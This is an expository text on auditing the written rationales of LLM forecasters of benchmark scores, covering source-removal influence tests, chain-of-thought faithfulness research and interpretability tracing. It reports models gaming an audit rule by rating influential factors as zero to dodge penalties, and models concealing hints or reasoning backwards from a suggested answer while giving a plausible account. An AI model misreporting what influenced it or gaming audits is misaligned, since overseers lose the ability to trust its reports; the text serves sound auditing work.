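An auditor can also remove sources that the rationale never mentions. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, do this for a question-answering system that retrieves ten documents and cites some of them. They leave out one document at a time, generate the answer again, and calculate the document's influence as

$$\text{influence} = 0.8 \times \text{change in the answer's words} + 0.2 \times \text{change in the citations}$$

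Each change ranges from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). A cited document is labeled "used" if its influence is high and "hallucinated citation" if its influence is low. An uncited document is labeled either "uncited influential" or "low influence".

In the worked example, the question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The system answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents it should have. The removal test labelled only one of those two as influential, along with seven of the eight uncited documents.

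This example probably exaggerates the problem. The system could cite at most two documents, so if eight were influential, at least six had to go uncited. The threshold for influence was also normally the median of the ten scores, so about half the documents would count as influential however small their effects were. The average influence was 0.97 out of 1, meaning that removing almost any document changed nearly the whole answer. This seems more likely to result from unstable wording than from all ten documents being informative.

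Faizan and Alharthi report influence for this example only. Measuring it for all 7,405 questions in their evaluation would have required about eleven runs per question.

The method suits benchmark forecasts better, because the auditor can measure influence in points. With 20 runs per version and a standard deviation of 1 point, an auditor could call a source influential if removing it moves the average by more than 0.6 points. A smaller change doesn't rule out an effect, since removing the source might lower the forecaster's confidence in 73 without changing the answer.

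### How the choice of tests can affect the explanation

Testing 50 sources with 20 runs each would take 1,000 runs, so auditors will often test only some of the sources. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that concentrating on the evidence the forecaster called important can reward a model for hiding what influenced it.

In their set-up, a model rates the importance of each factor in its input from 0 to 1. The auditor replaces a factor $n$ times and measures how often the answer changes. The penalty is the squared difference between the model's rating $p$ and this measured frequency. If the true frequency is $\Delta$, the expected penalty for a tested factor is

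$$(p-\Delta)^2 + \frac{\Delta(1-\Delta)}{n}$$

The second term is the error from making only a few replacements, and it applies even to an honest model. If a factor changes the answer half the time and the auditor makes three replacements, the honest model's expected penalty is 0.083. When the chance of testing a factor is proportional to its rating, the model can avoid the penalty by rating the factor at zero.

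A simulated agent that maximized its score falsely rated 36.9% of factors as zero. Adding a bonus for every factor reported made it claim that irrelevant factors mattered instead. When the auditor chose the tests without regard to the ratings, all the agent's reports were honest. Choosing just 10% of the tests this way made about 98% of the reports honest.

A 10% share won't always be enough. Suppose every factor changes the answer half the time and the auditor makes three replacements per factor. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, the share must then exceed 25% before honest ratings beat rating everything at zero. With ten replacements per factor, the required share falls to about 9%.

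The researchers then gave five commercial language models a choice of reports. The models overwhelmingly chose to hide the factors when the prompt listed the expected reward for each option and hiding had the highest. They exploited the rule much less when the prompt only described it. So the incentive is mainly a concern if developers use audit results to train or select a forecaster.

Random tests are worthwhile even without that incentive, because a model can be wrong about what influenced it. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash attributed its answer to one of ten paragraphs, but altering any of the ten changed the answer. The answer was "Not provided in the text", and the researchers compared answers as exact strings, so some changes may have been only in wording.

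An auditor who can run only ten tests on a benchmark forecaster might use seven on the evidence the rationale relies on. The other three should cover items chosen at random from the whole search log, including sources the forecaster rejected.

### When the results mislead

Removing one source at a time can miss the influence of evidence that appears in several. If the predecessor's score appears in two reports, removing either one leaves the score in the other, so the score will seem not to matter. The auditor has to remove both together. Four sources can be removed in 15 combinations, which would take 300 runs at 20 runs each. Ten sources have 1,023 combinations. For larger sets, Faizan and Alharthi point to ContextCite, which removes random combinations of sources and fits a simple model to estimate how much each source contributes.

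Deleting a score from the prompt could leave the answer unchanged even if the forecaster relied on that score. A peer's score may already have affected the baseline, and the forecaster may have memorized a famous predecessor's score. Changing the score is more informative than deleting it, but the forecaster may detect the conflict and use the memorized number.

The forecaster may also treat an edit as a typing error, for example if the auditor lowers a predecessor's score from 74 to 24. An 8-point change is less suspicious, unless it conflicts with nearby text, such as a sentence calling the model the best chart reader of its generation. When Zhang and colleagues tried other ways of editing the same factors, the average results barely changed, but the estimates for individual factors changed noticeably. An auditor should therefore try at least two versions of an edit before deciding that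 a particular citation had no influence.

A change of exactly the predicted size doesn't show that the stated reasoning caused it. The four peers at 70, 72, 74 and 76 have an average and a median of 73. Lowering the 76 to 68 reduces both to 71, so a forecaster that used the median while claiming to use the average would pass the test. Lowering it to 64 instead would reduce the average to 70 but the median only to 71, which would distinguish the two methods. Edits of several sizes can rule out more alternatives, but any other procedure that gives the same numbers will still pass.

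## How far a written rationale explains the number

Intervention tests take many reruns, and most people who receive a corrected estimate will only read the rationale. If it reads well, they may argue like this:

1. The rationale is coherent.
2. The evidence it cites is true.
3. The number follows from the evidence.
4. Therefore the rationale explains why the forecaster gave that number.

In the chart-reading example, an auditor can confirm the first three statements about the estimate of 73 by reading the rationale, opening the sources and repeating the arithmetic. The fourth statement doesn't follow from them, because the forecaster could have written the same rationale whether it averaged the reference models' scores, recalled the target model's score from a leaderboard, or took 5 points off the baseline because 5 is a round number.

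A rationale can be plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader, without being faithful, meaning that it reports how the model arrived at its number. Someone could give the evidence and the number 73 to a second language model that took no part in the forecast, and ask it to justify the number. Its rationale may be just as convincing, but it can't be a report of how the first model arrived at 73.

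### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test faithfulness by adding a cue to the prompt that influences the answer, then checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they used cues such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers, or an answer attributed to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, and the written reasoning justified the new answers without mentioning the cues.

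In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models, which write at length before answering. They added one of six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that didn't mention the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that did, so an auditor shouldn't take length as a sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

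Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to that answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The disclosure rate was 69.7% overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not reliably better. The type of hint mattered a lot:

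| What the hint says | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this answer as the key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to first place in the list, changed too few answers to compare. Like the first two hints, a baseline estimate is an answer that someone has already proposed, but the forecaster is supposed to use the baseline.

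These rates depend heavily on how the test works. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, the criteria for an acknowledgement were looser, and the hosted model may have changed between the two tests. A second way of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. The higher rates in 2026 are therefore poor evidence that models have become more open.

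In some cases, the model may also leave the hint out of its reasoning because it didn't use the hint. Adding any text to a prompt can change a model's answer, and with only four options the new answer will sometimes match the hint by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

Unlike most of these hints, a remembered benchmark score is correct. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If benchmark forecasters behave similarly, their rationales will hardly ever mention leakage that made the number more accurate.

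A rationale written for the user can leave out an influence that the model's preceding reasoning mentions, so an auditor should ask for both texts. A keyword search in Young's data found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that models recognize a hint's influence and suppress it in their output, but the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, so they had little reason to describe how they chose it.

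### Evidence that arrives through a search

Forecasters get much of their evidence from searches, which may make them less likely to disclose it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions along with clues to the user's views. One question was about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The clue was either in the user's message or in a tool's output. It was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer that preference.

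When an answer matched the preference, the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. Every model stated this decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when the same words were in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also stated it less often for raw material than for summaries. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between tool and message for only seven of the 15.

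This test is stricter than looking for a mention of the clue, because a model can mention a preference once and then follow it throughout without stating that it is doing so. A rationale can likewise list a predecessor's score without showing how much that score changed the estimate. But the experiment was about opinions, and an answer can match a preference by coincidence, so the gap may differ in size for benchmark forecasts.

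Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted clues. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025), a model had to say whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs, by comparing their hemispheres. When the question was whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, the model wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs, arguing that "south of" has no meaning for places on different continents.

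A rationale might persuade a reader who hasn't seen the same forecaster argue the opposite elsewhere. An auditor can look for this inconsistency by comparing rationales for upward and downward corrections. If a forecaster rejects a predecessor as too old when its score would lower the estimate, but relies on an equally old one when its score would raise the estimate, age didn't decide which predecessor to use.

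### The method a model describes and the method it uses

Researchers can sometimes trace how a model computes a number. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. One path through the network estimates the sum, while another computes its last digit, and together they give 95. But when a user asks Claude how it got the answer, its written explanation is the method taught in schools, carrying the 1.

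The model didn't get 95 by the method it describes, even though the steps it gives are correct and lead to 95. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of calculating.

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an equally unfamiliar method in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three mid-sized models that represent numbers as positions on a helix, and they propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating these positions with an algorithm they call "Clock".

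A second example is closer to forecasting because it involves a suggested answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. In the prompt, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and then multiplied it by 5, but the trace showed that it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5.

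To check this, the researchers suppressed the parts of the network that represented the 4, the 5 and the division, and the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the written steps consistently led to the new one. But when the model had to find the square root of 64, it always reached 8, whatever the prompt suggested. The same model therefore wrote faithful steps for a calculation it could do, but worked backwards from the suggested answer when it couldn't do the calculation.

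A forecaster could construct a correction in the same way. Suppose it recalls a score of 73 and the baseline is 78. It needs a correction of −5, so with a confidence weight of 0.8 the adjustments must average −6.25. A family adjustment of −6.5 and a peer adjustment of −6 give that average. The arithmetic is correct whether the forecaster started from the adjustments or from the recalled score, so a reader can't tell which came first by repeating it.

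Tracing can't yet settle such cases routinely. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work, according to Anthropic. The method also needs access to the model's internals, as do the probes that Sarfati and colleagues used. We know from these cases that a model's account can differ from its computation, but not how often it does.

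### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Hint experiments are designed to find failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that these tests miss what explanations do convey and become less informative as stronger models are no longer misled by the hints. They propose judging faithfulness by whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in a similar case.

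In their experiment, a model answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then had to predict the first one's answer for a real case that differed in at most two details. It made the prediction once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ is the share of correct predictions without explanations and $A_1$ the share with them, the measure is

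$$\text{normalized simulatability gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%, meaning that 30% of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong are now correct.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy in absolute terms. The average gain was 42.8% on diabetes cases but 6.0% on moral dilemmas.

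A plausible explanation might help the predictor just by adding context, whichever model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain from explanations fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack.

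But the substitute explanations kept 88% to 95% of the original gain. Some of that may be because different models use similar criteria, so one model's explanation could be partly true of another. Only a small part of the benefit clearly depends on self-knowledge.

Explanations can also make predictions worse. About 6% to 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

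The result is an average for yes-or-no questions, but an auditor could adapt the method to corrections. A person would read the forecaster's estimate, say 73, and predict the forecaster's new estimate after one peer's score changes, first without the rationale and then with it. If the person's average error fell from 2.0 points to 1.4, the rationale would have removed 30% of the error. Repeating the test with another model's rationale would show how much of the improvement depends on the forecaster's own rationale.

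### When a task needs written steps

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them. The written reasoning should then be more informative, because it has to include at least some of the steps the answer depends on. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) makes this argument.

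*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes experiments in which researchers added mistakes to models' reasoning or paraphrased it. The models relied heavily on the written steps on some tasks and mostly ignored them on others.

A model probably doesn't need written steps to correct an estimate by a few points. The four reference models in the chart-reading example scored between 70 and 74, and a model that can add 36 and 59 without writing anything down can probably settle on 73 the same way. The forecaster that Sarfati and colleagues studied also gave mostly the same answers when it had to respond immediately.

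However, STAR's error fell slightly when the forecaster wrote out its reasoning first. Unless that was just variation between runs, writing out the reasoning changed at least some of the numbers, though not necessarily for the reasons given in the text.

Some forecasts require a calculation, such as the probability that a share price will cross a threshold given its volatility. One solution is to have the model write a program that produces the answer, as in Faithful CoT, a method by Lyu and colleagues that Young describes. The program accurately shows how the answer was computed, but the approach doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning. For a benchmark correction, code could guarantee that the averaging and weighting were done as written, but the choice of peers and the confidence weight would remain as hard to explain as before.

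An auditor can test whether a particular forecaster's estimate depends on its written steps by editing them. In the template for the chart-reading benchmark, the forecaster writes that the peers' mean is 72. The auditor changes this to 66, leaves the evidence unchanged and lets the forecaster continue from there. The peer adjustment becomes −12, so the final estimate should fall from 72.8 to 70.4. If it stays near 73, the forecaster either did not use the written figure or corrected it. The text that follows the edit may show which.

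### Reasoning text as working state

Even when a model needs its written steps to reach an answer, they may not explain how it got there. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard and whose memory is wiped every ten seconds. Between wipes, the person can read the board and add one word. The board has to hold what the person needs to continue, but not how they worked anything out. The person might also use abbreviations that mean something different to an observer.

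They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that appears in many counting problems. A program that calculates one number at a time and adds it to a list would produce 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42. It needs all five earlier numbers to calculate the sixth:

$$1 \times 14 + 1 \times 5 + 2 \times 2 + 5 \times 1 + 14 \times 1 = 42$$

The list contains none of these multiplications, so someone who sees only the list can't tell how the program got 42. Another program could add 10 to every number it stores and subtract 10 when it reads them back. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52, and it would still get 42. The first program shows that text a program needs can leave out steps of the computation, and the second shows that a program can use the text differently from how a reader would interpret it.

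A benchmark rationale could be incomplete in the same way. It might contain the figures 71, 72 and 73, and the forecaster might need the first two to reach the third, but a reader couldn't tell from the text how much weight each had.

The second possibility seems less likely for ordinary reasoning. Models learn from large amounts of human writing, so they should tend to use words and numbers in their usual senses. Levy and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it open. They overstate their case when they say that reasoning text in general isn't a faithful explanation. The explanation in the square-root example was faithful, and explanations help to predict behaviour. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that the text is often incomplete and a reader can't tell when.

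Later work suggests that reasoning text contains information that ordinary reading misses. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) ran a small reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, ten times on each question and ten more times with each part of the question removed. They then trained copies of the model to read a single run and predict either how often the same answer would recur or how much each removal would affect the answer.

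The trained copies were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same text as ordinary English. The reasoning was useful to the copies, because they did worse when the researchers withheld it. A trained reader could learn, for instance, which kinds of hesitation precede a change of answer, so the result doesn't require a hidden code. The approach worked well only when the reader started from the weights of the model it was reading, which rules it out for commercial forecasters whose weights are private.

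### What a rationale deserves credit for

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wenshuo Wang, 2026) argues that researchers give language models too much credit for explaining people's decisions when the models predict those decisions and attach plausible reasons. Predicting a decision, giving a plausible rationale and explaining the decision are separate achievements that each need their own evidence. A system could predict a decision well and then write a persuasive rationale unrelated to what caused it.

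The argument concerns human decisions, but it extends naturally to a forecaster's account of its own number:

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The forecaster predicts well | Lower error than the baseline on hidden scores | Why it chose each number |
| The rationale is a good argument | Citations that pass the checks, and arithmetic that works | Whether the argument produced the number |
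| The rationale explains the number | Edits to the evidence that move the number as the rationale implies | Whether this holds for other models and benchmarks |

Before accepting that a rationale explains the number, Wenshuo Wang would require a specific claim to test, such as "the peers' mean determined half of the adjustment". "The forecaster considered similar models" is too vague. The evidence must suit the claim and rule out weaker possibilities, such as that the forecaster recalled 73 and wrote its reasons afterwards. The conclusion must apply only to the cases tested.

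Mayne and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they compared models' own explanations with substitutes. A substitute's author knows the answer and writes a plausible story about it, so the comparison helps show whether a model's own explanation is more than that. The models' own explanations did better, so they deserve some credit as explanations, but the narrow margin suggests the credit should be modest.

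Wenshuo Wang also answers several opposing views, including the pragmatic view that a rationale counts as an explanation if it helps someone understand or challenge a decision. This view is reasonable when the only question is whether to accept the estimate of 73, because a reader can judge the argument on its merits, but it doesn't help predict what the forecaster will do next time.

Others point out that people's accounts of their own decisions are unreliable too. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, people gave convincing reasons for choices they hadn't made, after the researchers secretly switched the outcome. Wenshuo Wang replies that psychologists treat such accounts as data to test, and that the same approach is right for a forecaster's rationale. A forecaster is easier to test than a person in one respect, because an auditor can rerun it from the same starting point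 with a single score changed.

The order in which a model works can reduce its opportunity to write reasons to fit a number. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) studied language models that choose the better of two summaries of a document and explain the choice. The study kept the summaries the same and changed only the labels, for example by swapping the names of the systems that had written them. Both the verdicts and the explanations shifted towards the labels.

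The models were much more stable when they had to write notes on each summary, with quotations from the source, before giving any scores. They could not edit the notes afterwards and had to base the scores on them. A forecaster could likewise commit to its references and adjustments before giving a final number. This would prevent it from revising its reasons later, but it could still settle on a number before writing them.

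### What an unfaithful rationale is still good for

Readers can check a rationale as an argument even if it had no part in producing the number. If the target model's predecessor and peers scored between 70 and 74, those scores are evidence about the target model whether or not the forecaster used them, and a reader can accept an estimate of 73 on that basis. But if the same evidence would support anything from 71 to 75, the forecaster's choice of 73 is no reason to prefer 73 within that range, unless its past record justifies extra confidence.

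The auditor can also use the citations as a reading list, which may save hours of searching but doesn't replace the full search log.

A rationale is also a hypothesis about what caused the number. If the peers' scores are the stated cause, the auditor can start the intervention tests with those scores. This is a better starting point than a random source because explanations improve predictions of behaviour on average.

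An auditor can't use an unfaithful rationale to predict where the forecaster will go wrong. Suppose the rationale attributes the estimate to the peers, but the forecaster recalled the score from its training data. An auditor who believed the rationale would expect large errors when good peers are scarce. The errors would instead appear for models released after the training data ended, including those with good peers.

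Nor can a rationale show that nothing else influenced the number. Suppose a remembered score influences 20% of a forecaster's corrections, and the forecaster admits this 70% of the time. Among the rationales that mention no remembered score, the share with a hidden influence is

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.30}{0.20 \times 0.30 + 0.80} \approx 7\%$$

Silence would then be fairly reassuring. But if the forecaster admits it only 2% of the time, close to DeepSeek-R1's rate for helpful hints, the share is 19.7%, almost the same as before the auditor read the rationale.
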